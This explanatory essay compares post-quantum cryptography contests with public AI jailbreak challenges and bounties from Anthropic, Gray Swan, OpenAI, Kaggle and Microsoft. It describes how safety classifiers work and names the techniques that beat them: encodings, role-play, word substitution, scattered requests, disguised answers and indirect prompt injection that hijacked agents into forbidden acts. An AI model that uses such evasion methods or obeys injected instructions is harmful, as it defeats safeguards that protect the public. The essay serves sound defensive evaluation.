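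Costello's paper also describes Microsoft's *SIKE Cryptographic Challenge*, which from 9 June 2021 offered $5,000 for breaking the smaller of two miniature versions of SIKE and $50,000 for breaking the larger. Costello explains that the team chose sizes that would take a lot of computing to break unless someone made a real breakthrough, which would put them well within reach. Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto won the $5,000 after 80 days with a large search of a kind the designers had planned for. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, who had also broken the full-size scheme, claimed the $50,000 on 22 July 2022, the same month NIST moved SIKE into its fourth round.

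In SIKE, each of two people takes a secret walk through an enormous network of elliptic curves and publishes the curve where the walk ends. An attacker has to reconstruct the walk. Each person also publishes where the walk carries two agreed points, so that both can compute the same key. In *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru used those points and a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997 to test guesses about the secret. The attacker guesses a small piece of it and runs a computation from the guess. The computation ends at a pair of elliptic curves joined in a particular way if the guess is right, and almost never does if the guess is wrong.

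An attacker can therefore find the secret a digit or two at a time. At SIKE's smallest full size, the secret has 137 digits in base 3, or about 2^217 possible values. Costello's table listed the most efficient known attack without a quantum computer at about 2^117 steps. With the new test, an attacker needs to run the computation only a few hundred times.

| Version of SIKE | First announced time | Time in the final paper |
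|---|---|---|
| $5,000 prize version | 4 minutes | 55 seconds |
| $50,000 prize version | 6 minutes | 85 seconds |
| Smallest full size | 62 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Largest full size | About 20 hours | 3 hours 15 minutes |

All these times are for a single processor core. The forum user Doge Protocol (2022) relayed the first three early figures to NIST's mailing list in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. Two days later, Sutherland (2022) gave the fourth in a talk, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*. The attack then sped up mainly because the developers of Magma, the algebra software it runs on, improved the arithmetic.

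There were warnings before the laptop attack on Rainbow, because its security had fallen in steps, but hardly any before SIKE was broken. The cryptographer Chris Peikert, quoted in a news article reposted by StatNano (2022), said that a serious attack usually comes soon after a system attracts attention or after a series of smaller advances. He said there had been essentially no progress in attacking SIKE for 11 or 12 years, and then a total break.

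Specialists had worried about the published points, however. Christophe Petit had used them to attack lopsided variants of the scheme, though not SIKE itself. Costello wrote that if such attacks ever worked on SIKE, its designers could hide some information about the starting curve, which would make the scheme somewhat slower and its keys somewhat larger. That repair would have failed, because soon after the break Damien Robert extended the attack to starting curves about which the attacker has no such information. NIST's fourth-round page now includes the SIKE team's statement that SIKE and SIDH "are insecure and should not be used".

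### Schneier's case against contests

In December 1998, during the AES competition, Schneier published an essay called *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*. It was about companies that offered a large sum to anyone who could crack their product and then advertised that nobody had. He thought the rules of such contests were unfair, the analysis uncontrolled and the prizes too small, and he concluded that surviving one proved very little.

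His best example of unfair rules is FEAL, a Japanese cipher of the 1980s. Its designers published an encrypted file and offered a prize for recovering the plaintext. Nobody won, but cryptographers repeatedly broke FEAL by other means, including differential and linear cryptanalysis. The contest gave entrants only the encrypted text, while analysts normally assume that an attacker also has some matching plaintext or can even choose it. It also offered no reward for partial results.

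This objection is much weaker against standards competitions. NIST's candidates came with full specifications, and any published weakness counted. Beullens's 2020 attack did not recover any keys, so it would have won nothing in a contest like FEAL's, but in NIST's process it was a reason to doubt a finalist more than a year before the practical attack.

The competitions do less to address uncontrolled analysis. NIST cannot tell outside cryptographers what to work on, and 69 candidates were bound to get unequal attention. Published papers at least let readers see what some of the attackers tried. Chloe Martindale and Lorenz Panny, for instance, described a range of failed attacks on SIKE and thought it extremely unlikely that Petit's method could work against the version in the competition. Castryck and Decru later exploited the same published points in a different way, so even a careful record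 of failures covered only the ideas Martindale and Panny had thought of.

Schneier objected to prizes partly because they pay too little for an expert's time. At $125 an hour, a $10,000 prize pays for 80 hours of work, and the expert may find nothing or lose to someone faster. At that rate, SIKE's $50,000 prize would have paid for ten weeks. He argued that cryptographers do better to take paid work or to attack systems whose weaknesses they can publish. A standards competition gives them results to publish, and a paper that eliminates a finalist can make a career. Rival teams also have a motive to break each other's entries, as they did with MAGENTA.

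Schneier made an exception for RSA's DES and factoring contests, which he called fair because researchers were already interested in those problems and the prizes only drew attention to them. He also approved of the AES competition and of a $10,000 prize that his firm offered for the best criticism of Twofish, its AES candidate. He had an obvious interest in those last two, but he was right to distinguish the Twofish prize, which analysts could win with any kind of finding, from commercial contests that paid only for success at a task the sponsor had chosen.

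A reply on the Cypherpunks mailing list (1998) added the objection that someone who breaks a product during a contest may say nothing, wait until the product ships and then profit from the flaw. This can happen in standards competitions too, and a flaw in a cipher that the whole internet will use is worth far more to a spy agency than a flaw in one company's product. The main protection is that someone else may still find the same flaw and publish it.

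SIKE is strong evidence for the remaining claim, that survival proves little. Schneier preferred to measure trust by how much analysis a system had been through, and SIKE had been through a decade of it under fair rules before it was broken. AES has done much better, so long survival has some value. But nobody in 2021 could have told from the two records alone whether SIKE would last as AES has.

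NIST responded by not relying on a single problem. Its main choice for agreeing on keys, ML-KEM, relies on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST also selected HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, partly so that one mathematical breakthrough could not leave users without a standard. Researchers are still testing the lattice problems. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on them. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and a related signature standard. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and that the other three papers support the security of lattice schemes.

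### When public attack is informative

These cases suggest six conditions under which people can learn something reliable from a public attack, whether it succeeds or fails.

1. Attackers have the full specification. A contest on a reduced version also needs a clear link to the real one. Microsoft published the code that generated its SIKE instances, and Costello set their sizes using the same security analysis as the full scheme. He complained that he couldn't see how the existing contests on lattice problems related to the lattice schemes in NIST's competition.

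2. The designers state a security claim that an attack could refute. NIST's lowest category requires that an attack cost at least as much as finding a 128-bit AES key, which it put at 2^143 elementary logic operations. Beullens estimated the laptop attack on Rainbow at 2^61, which left nothing to argue about. Smaller gaps do leave room for argument. Estimates after Beullens's earlier attack stood at 2^127, and Rainbow's designers still maintained that the scheme qualified.

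3. Enough of the attackers have the right skills and a reason to use them. Costello guessed that orders of magnitude more people could sketch the main lattice problem than could sketch SIKE's. He considered this an obstacle to adoption, but it also means that SIKE's ten years probably contained less expert attention than ten years of work on lattices.

4. The attackers have enough time. For a DES key search, anyone can calculate in advance how much is enough. For a new mathematical problem nobody can. Costello proposed counting the years since the last improvement in the best attack, and by that measure SIKE looked excellent a year before it fell. HAWK looked good until shortly before its break, too. dustin...@nist.gov (2026) announced in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* that it was one of nine signature schemes to advance. About eleven weeks later SC Media reported that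 the new attack recovered a key for HAWK's small challenge version in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

5. People publish what they find, including partial attacks and failures. Without the papers on Rainbow from 2020, its users would have had no warning. Without Martindale and Panny's list, later analysts might have repeated the same attempts on SIKE.

6. No users are at risk while the attackers work. For encryption this has to include future risk, because an eavesdropper can store messages now and decrypt them after someone publishes a break. Early adopters can limit the danger by combining a new scheme with an established one, so that an attacker has to break both. Costello expected most systems to do this during the move to post-quantum cryptography, and anyone who had paired SIKE with a conventional key exchange would have kept the conventional protection when SIKE failed.

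## Anthropic's week-long jailbreak challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by a new set of classifiers. Among AI jailbreak contests, this is the closest counterpart to the release of an experimental cipher. Anthropic wanted to stress-test the classifiers before putting them into production, so no customers depended on them yet. A break could do little damage, because people who wanted harmful answers could get them more easily from the ordinary version, which was already in public use and had no such classifiers.

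Anthropic published only part of its design, whereas Blaze and Schneier had printed every detail of MacGuffin. In a January 2025 paper, Anthropic gave the full list of forbidden chemical-weapons topics and the input classifier's instructions, but it left out some details for security and did not release the classifiers.

### How the classifiers learn what to block

Anthropic calls its list of forbidden and permitted content a constitution, hence the name Constitutional Classifiers. The forbidden half of the chemical-weapons version covers getting, making and using the most tightly controlled chemicals. The permitted half ranges from the chemistry of fireworks to making a sandwich, and includes forging an ID because these classifiers only have to catch content about chemical weapons. A classifier that reliably recognizes harmless requests can be stricter with the rest, and Anthropic found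 that training on examples from the permitted half improved robustness by more than 40%.

The examples come from a version of Claude that Anthropic trained to help with any request, since the ordinary version would refuse to write many of them. For the prototype, Anthropic also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones. Anthropic dropped this material from the later version because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden topics and made the training signal less clear.

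The input classifier is a language model that reads the whole prompt and completes a sentence stating whether the conversation was harmful. Anthropic also trained it to block any attempt to set up a code with the model, whatever the code conceals.

The output classifier has a harder job because users see an answer while the model is still writing it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. For a training answer of T tokens, Anthropic adjusts the classifier to minimize

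λ · L + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Here y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and p_t is the estimate after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty equal to −log p_t for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one. L measures how badly the classifier predicts ordinary text, and λ sets how much L counts. Because the penalty applies at every token, training favors a classifier that recognizes a harmful answer early. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, the system still stopped too late in 117 cases, after letting harmful material through.

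Chemists faced a higher refusal rate than average. The later version blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### The invited bounty of 2024

Anthropic had run its earlier two-month bounty on a prototype through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. It invited 405 of 800 applicants and counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 requests and triggered the classifiers at least three times. The ten questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the system's architecture to the participants.

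The figure of more than 3,000 hours is the low end of an estimate. Anthropic divided the program into short time slots, counted those in which each participant sent a request, and set the length of a slot to fit the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. It is sensible to quote the low end because people may overstate their hours.

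Participants sent in 113 reports. Software compared each answer with a checklist of details drawn from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. For most of the program, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. Anthropic paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

Nine reports succeeded on more than six of the ten questions, but none succeeded on all ten. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five, and the best participant succeeded on only six, even with several reports combined. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question, but only four on the hardest.

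One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and did not count the report. Cryptographers similarly distinguish a flaw in a cipher from a flaw in the program that runs it. Excluding the report was a fair way to judge the method, but the bug would have been just as useful to an attacker.

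The prototype's record is less impressive than it sounds because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. On the other hand, the highest-scoring reports mostly came from exploiting the grading. Participants reworded questions until they were almost harmless, or got very long answers that happened to cover many items on the checklist. Anthropic reviewed some of these answers by hand and judged them much less useful than their scores indicated.

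Anthropic later replayed a sample of the participants' requests to measure how much each layer of protection contributed. With only Claude's own training, about 14% of the requests produced a passing answer. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Even a model with no safety training gave a passing answer only 16% of the time, probably because so many participants had changed the questions. Nearly all the protection against these attackers therefore came from the classifiers rather than from Claude's trained refusals.

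### The public week

The public challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and participants had to pass them one at a time. An automated grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic kept the classifiers unchanged all week so that everyone attacked the same system. That system was presumably the updated version, which Anthropic had trained to block chemical-weapons content.

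The challenge began without a prize. On 5 February, two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. On 9 February, as The Decoder (2025) reported, Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that one person had done it, though without a universal jailbreak. By the time the challenge closed there were four winning entries:

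- Valen Tagliabue was the first to pass all eight levels and won the $10,000.
- Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, found the universal jailbreak and won the $20,000.
- Hunter Senft-Grupp's method was on the border of universal. He had to supply parts of the answer to pass the last question and substantially adapt the method for some of the others.
- Andres Aldana also passed all eight levels.

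According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, two of the four entries relied on several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic added prizes for the two winners who had not qualified for the original prizes, bringing the total to $55,000.

The most successful techniques were ciphers and other encodings, role-play, replacing harmful words with innocent ones, and prompt injection (inserting text that an AI system mistakes for instructions). Participants in the 2024 bounty had tried all four without finding a universal jailbreak. Known kinds of attack thus broke Anthropic's classifiers, as they had broken MacGuffin. The public challenge drew many more people than the bounty, and the updated classifiers had to let through many requests that the prototype would have blocked. Either difference could explain why the same types of attack now worked, but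 nobody ran the comparison that would separate their effects.

### Who counts as an attacker

Anthropic published two sets of totals for the week.

| | People who passed at least one question | Everyone who tried |
|---|---|---|
| People | 339 | 13,960 |
| Chats | More than 300,000 | More than 800,000 |
| Estimated hours | About 3,700 | More than 10,000 |

The smaller numbers appear in the main text of the results, and the larger ones in a footnote. Anthropic explained that it filtered the users to see how the system had performed against people with jailbreaking experience. The filter removes many casual visitors. The 339 users it kept were 2.4% of the total but accounted for more than a third of the hours, averaging 11 hours and nearly 900 chats each. The other 13,621 averaged under half an hour and fewer than 40 chats.

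But the filter selects people by success rather than experience. If a skilled attacker spent 20 hours on the first question and failed, the smaller totals exclude both the attacker and the 20 hours. The 2024 bounty counted people as active according to how much they had tried, so its 183 participants are not comparable with the 339. The effort per universal jailbreak is nearly three times as large on the wider count.

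HackerOne gave the 339 simply as the number of participants, with no mention of the other 13,621.

Leike had already given the figures of 3,700 hours and 300,000 messages when he announced the first full pass on 9 February. Either participants did little more work before the challenge closed, or Anthropic reused those totals for the whole week. The universal jailbreak came after Leike's announcement, so the number of hours worked before it is known only roughly.

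### The grader's mistakes

The grader was a Claude model that compared each answer with one from an unguarded model and decided whether the two shared enough detail. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of submissions for the fourth question. Anthropic later found that about 1% of the refused submissions for that question would have passed if the grader had been a model without Claude's training to refuse and had first decoded disguised text. Across all questions, the outcome would have changed for 0.26% of submissions.

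Most people who got a refusal ran the grader again. Errors this rare could still have changed the results, because few people got near the end. Only two participants passed the seventh question but not the eighth. Anthropic regraded their submissions after correcting the errors, and the number of full passes remained at four.

These figures mainly concern answers that the grader wrongly held back. The grading in the 2024 bounty had mostly made the opposite error of accepting long or evasive answers. Anthropic gave no figure for how often that happened during the public week.

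### Was the demo easier than a real attack?

One of Anthropic's two reasons for thinking so was the grader, which told participants right away whether an answer was good enough. Criminals would have to test an answer by following its instructions, which is slow and difficult.

This is a good argument about novices, the people Anthropic is most worried about, because they can't tell a correct procedure from a plausible one. It applies less to a trained chemist, who can judge many answers by reading them. The grader also didn't help with the first obstacle, getting past the classifiers, because any user can see when the system blocks a request. Participants in the bounty had one resubmission and found no universal jailbreak, while those in the public week could keep using the grader and found one. These results fit the argument but support it only weakly, because the programs differed in so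 many other ways.

Anthropic's other reason was that it had not changed the classifiers during the challenge. In normal operation it could watch for users who repeatedly triggered them, investigate, and update the classifiers when it found a weakness. Someone who sends 900 suspicious requests in a week should be easy to notice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) also recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because a defense that judges each one separately can miss them.

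The second reason is sound in principle, but the challenge provided no evidence for it. Participants attacked the classifiers, and nobody tested whether Anthropic's staff would have spotted the winners in time. Updating a classifier also doesn't help when an attacker already has the answer.

Anthropic didn't mention the ways the demo was harder than a real attack. The most important is the deadline, since a real attacker could have kept going. All four full passes came in the last two days, when participants had presumably learned a good deal about the system. Anthropic also offered no prize money for the first two days, and the top prize required one method that worked on all eight questions, although critics of that standard point out that some attackers would need far fewer answers. It isn't clear that the demo was easier than a real attack overall.

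### The successor and its record

Anthropic went back to invited testers. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a bounty of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks against updated classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The program ran until 18 May, and Anthropic kept it small so that it could give participants prompt feedback. On 22 May, Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4.

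In January 2026, Anthropic published a successor called Constitutional Classifiers++, along with the results of further attacks on the first system. The first system did much worse against these attacks than in the public week. Testers found 13 high-risk flaws, which Anthropic defined as methods that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 were universal, and testers reported that these took an average of 27 hours each to find. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the public announcement of the successor, mentions only one universal jailbreak in the first system.

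The testers had exploited two general weaknesses. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through harmless text, and others disguised the answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked the answer without the question. Both kinds of attack made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on difficult GPQA questions fell from 74% to 49% in one such attack and to 32% in another.

Anthropic first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. This made disguised answers easier to recognize but increased the computation required by 50%. To reduce it, Anthropic introduced a two-stage system in which a small classifier checks every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The first stage can have many false alarms because a flag triggers a second check instead of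 a refusal.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. For every token Claude writes, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. It averages over several tokens so that one odd word does not set it off. The probe adds almost no computation because Claude has to compute the activations anyway. In Anthropic's worked example, for an open model from Google, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. When the probe flags a conversation, a second classifier reads it, and the system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. The probe flagged about 5.5% of ordinary traffic.

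| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system, retested | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | None | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% | 3.5 |

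The saving in cost is clearly enormous, but the improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The company reported that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from a sample of 5,000 conversations in early 2025. When Anthropic measured the first system again for the new paper, the system refused 0.073% of traffic. The final version therefore refuses about a third less than the first, and slightly more than the two intermediate systems.

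The evidence that the final system is harder to break is promising but thin. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours of work. At the first system's rates, they would have found about 3.7 high-risk flaws and 1.1 universal jailbreaks in their 198,000 attempts. If flaws appeared at random at those rates, testers would still find at most one high-risk flaw about 12% of the time and no universal jailbreak about 32% of the time. Anthropic also changed the guarded model, half of the questions and the rewards between tests, which makes the comparison even less certain.

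Whether a bounty turns up a jailbreak also depends on who takes part. Testers in the bounty found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system, but Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. In February 2026, UK AISI reported that an automated attack that experts had spent months developing had produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard of its bounty. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest known attack evaded the deployed classifiers on 92% to 100% of test prompts across three newer Claude models, and that the models lost almost no ability.

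## How other jailbreak contests and bounties are built

Gray Swan, one of the two firms that tested prototypes of Anthropic's classifiers, also runs public contests in which anyone can attack models from several companies. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 such contests since September 2024, covering 147 models and 8.5 million conversations, with more than $1 million paid in prizes. OpenAI prefers private bounties for jailbreaks on dangerous biology, in which selected people attack one model at a time and sign a nondisclosure agreement.

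### The 2024 championship

Gray Swan's first contest, the Jailbreaking Championship, opened on 7 September 2024 with 25 chatbots. Under the rules in *Announcing the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship*, a participant broke a model by getting it to comply with three harmful requests. The first person to break each model won $1,000, or $2,000 if it was one of the last five unbroken. The ten people who broke the most models also won $1,000 each, for a total of $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan (2024) counted 631 participants, who made 100,000 attempts.

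According to the same announcement, the contest would end once a set number of people had broken every model, so it could only show how long each model lasted. Two years later, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that open-source models from Chinese labs were often broken within minutes. He said models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever attackers could usually break them within about a day.

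Fredrikson was recalling the times roughly, and they are hard to compare. The prize was $1,000 for each of the first 20 models broken, so a sensible entrant would have started with the weak ones. The stronger models may have lasted longer partly because fewer people attacked them at first.

In October 2024 Gray Swan turned the contest into a permanent website, the Arena.

### The 2025 agent contest

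From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan and UK AISI ran a much larger contest on AI agents, models that can act through tools such as email or a shopping site. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper from the two organizations, describes 22 models and 44 simulated scenarios. In each scenario, the attacker had to make the agent do one forbidden thing, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. Some attacks were direct, with the attacker talking to the agent. Others used indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads while doing its job, such as a web page or a log file. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct ones.

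Anyone could register for Gray Swan's UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, but entrants had to write their attacks by hand and keep them private until 30 days after the contest ended. The models had code names, and entrants who tried to identify them could be disqualified. A panel of AI judges ruled on each submission immediately, and entrants who disagreed could appeal to human experts at UK AISI and its American counterpart. The organizers added new scenarios and models every week. They also set aside $10,000 for entrants who found harmless requests that the agents refused.

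In the contest reported by Gray Swan (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed in every scenario. Gray Swan published a success rate for each model, ranging from 1.47% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode enabled to 6.49% against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Seven of the 22 models kept their code names in the results at the labs' request. The sponsoring labs received the full set of attacks.

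The number of successes overstates the number of flaws. Most of the $171,800 in prizes rewarded quantity, and the whole pool comes to less than $3 per break. A break counted once for each combination of person, model and scenario, so anyone who found an attack that worked widely had good reason to reuse it. The paper identifies clusters of nearly identical attacks that had each worked in at least five scenarios and on at least two models. Relying on such totals is risky. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more prompt-injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A bigger collection may hold the same attack many times over.

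The contest was also too easy for its best entrants. Five people tied for first place with 924 breaks each. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, the maximum was 968, but two of the models were added late, so the five had probably broken everything available to them. The success rates show which models were easier to break, but because every model failed in every scenario, no score could have shown that a model was hard enough to break.

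### Later contests in the Arena

In late 2025 Gray Swan ran a contest on indirect prompt injection alone, in which attackers had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, counts 464 attackers, 13 models and more than 272,000 attacks. The main part took two weeks and covered 37 forbidden behaviors, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The organizers gave each participant a different set of false names for the models and listed them alphabetically, with the first one selected by default. If everyone had seen the same names, the same model would have been first on every list and would probably have received more attacks than the rest.

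*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards, reports that attackers again broke every model at least once. But the models differed sharply in how well they resisted attack, and the more capable ones were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. Breaking a resistant model is therefore more useful to an attacker than breaking a weak one, although a contest that pays per break rewards both equally.

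Gray Swan held further rounds through the first eight months of 2026 and relaunched the Arena on 20 October with a contest called IPI Black. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week through 2 November. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the contest as a three-week bounty against production agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a model in a real product. This is more realistic than the simulated tools of 2025 because an attack has to get past the same software that customers use.

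### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI opened its first biology bounty in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. The *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, starting each time from a fresh chat. The first team to get all ten answers using several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI invited some entrants and chose others from applications that included a brief track record and a 150-word plan. A nondisclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

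The company has changed the terms several times since.

- For GPT-5, with testing from 16 September 2025, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the prizes but added that the winning prompt must not trigger moderation.
- For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* cut the challenge to five questions and listed no separate prize for using several prompts. The bounty covered the model only in Codex Desktop, a coding application, and testing ran from 28 April to 27 July 2026, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.
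- In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private program, raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, and made GPT-5.6 the only target after 27 July.

These changes would make it hard to compare the bounties even if OpenAI published the results. If the questions are equally difficult, a prompt that has to work on five is easier to find than one that has to work on ten. Having to avoid moderation makes the task harder. OpenAI also didn't promise to keep its defenses fixed. When it announced the first bounty, it said it was still strengthening the agent's protections, so an entrant who spent a month on the problem may have attacked several different systems.

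None of the announcements reports how many people took part, how long they worked or whether anyone won. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's testing, covers work by four private red-teaming firms and UK AISI but gives no bounty results. OpenAI has a good reason to keep a working biology jailbreak secret, but publishing the number of entrants, their hours and their success rate wouldn't help attackers. Anthropic published all three for its 2024 bounty.

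OpenAI has a separate public bounty for other kinds of abuse and safety problems. When it announced the bounty, OpenAI said it would accept reports of problems that posed a real risk even if they did not meet the definition of a security flaw.

### An open-weight model

A 2025 contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, gave attackers far more access to the target model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers, so entrants could study its internal workings as well as its replies. They published their methods on Kaggle.

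Nils Durner, who took part, singled out an entry by Charles Ye and Jasmine C. They recorded the model's activations and trained a classifier on them to test their explanation of why their jailbreak worked. Their write-up included the code. The jailbreak also worked on o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public.

This comes much closer to cryptanalysis than the Arena does. Rijmen and Preneel explained why MacGuffin's S-boxes let differences through, which was useful to designers of other ciphers. An entrant who sees only a chat window can report that a prompt worked but has to guess why.

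Because the weights are open, however, OpenAI cannot repair the copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone running one can leave out the filters a company would normally put around it. The contest therefore tested the model's own training, only one of the layers that protect a commercial service. Anthropic's replay of its 2024 bounty had shown that this layer may contribute little against determined attackers.

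### Anthropic's standing program for Fable 5

When Anthropic brought its Claude Fable 5 model back into service after a shutdown in 2026, it opened a year-round program on HackerOne where security researchers can report jailbreaks for getting help with cyberattacks. Anthropic announced no payment terms or closing date, but its announcement describes in much more detail than OpenAI's bounty terms what the classifiers are supposed to stop.

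The announcement sorts requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers should block everything in the worst one, which includes writing ransomware and sabotaging power or water systems. They should also block "high-risk dual use", such as developing a working exploit, which criminals do but security professionals also do every day. They block a large share of the low-risk category as a safety margin and allow the rest. Harmless work, such as fixing a known bug, should get through. A researcher can use these categories to tell whether a prompt has bypassed the safeguards or got an answer that Anthropic was willing to allow.

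Anthropic also published a draft scale that rates how serious a cyber jailbreak is from 0 to 4, with each step several times worse than the one before. The score depends on how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors.

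The table sets Gray Swan's 2025 contest beside one of OpenAI's bounties and the Fable 5 program.

| | Gray Swan's agent contest, 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty | Anthropic's Fable 5 program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 22 models in 44 scenarios | One model, five questions | Cyber safeguards of one model |
| Who may enter | Anyone who registers | Invited people and successful applicants | Security researchers |
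| What attackers know | Not even the model's name | The model's name | The model's name and what its classifiers should block |
| Time | 30 days | 13 weeks | No closing date |
| Judge | AI panel, with appeals to government experts | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Money | $171,800, shared by 161 people | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, later raised to $50,000 | No terms announced |
| Changes during testing | New scenarios and models every week | No promise to keep defenses fixed | Classifiers may change in response to feedback |
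| Publicity | Success rates and a paper; entrants may publish after 30 days | Nondisclosure agreement covers everything | Categories and severity scale, but no results so far |

### Attacking without the design

Cryptanalysts learn most from a public attack when they have the cipher's full design. Most people who attack AI models for a prize have only a text box, the model's replies and perhaps the grader's verdict. This is fair to the companies, because an ordinary criminal has little more, and Gray Swan said in its first announcement that it wanted to mimic real-life settings. But if the attackers fail, nobody can tell whether the safeguards are strong or the attackers just didn't know how they worked.

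Organizers can reveal more without disclosing the whole system. Microsoft did so in LLMail-Inject, a contest on indirect prompt injection that ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) post *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) names the defenses and explains how they work. One of them, spotlighting, marks outside text so that a model can distinguish that text from its instructions. Entrants could then design attacks against the actual defenses. MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) lists better defenses as one of the contest's aims.

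OpenAI also gives more information to attackers it trusts. For GPT-5.6, the four private firms could read the reasoning of the AI monitoring conversations and see immediately how the classifiers labeled each message. UK AISI also had the exact wording of the policies. It found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours.

The access must have helped UK AISI, and OpenAI pointed out that real attackers would not have it. But it also makes the test more informative. If UK AISI had found nothing even with it, users would have had much more reason for confidence than they get when bounty entrants who had only the product find nothing.

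### Claims that nobody can refute

NIST told the designers of post-quantum schemes how much work an attack had to require, so anyone who found an attack requiring less had proved that a scheme missed its target. OpenAI's system card says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that the company tries to ensure an attacker would need "considerable time and effort" to find one. This is an honest aim, but no result could contradict it because it sets no threshold. If someone found a universal jailbreak in 40 hours, OpenAI could call that considerable and a critic could disagree.

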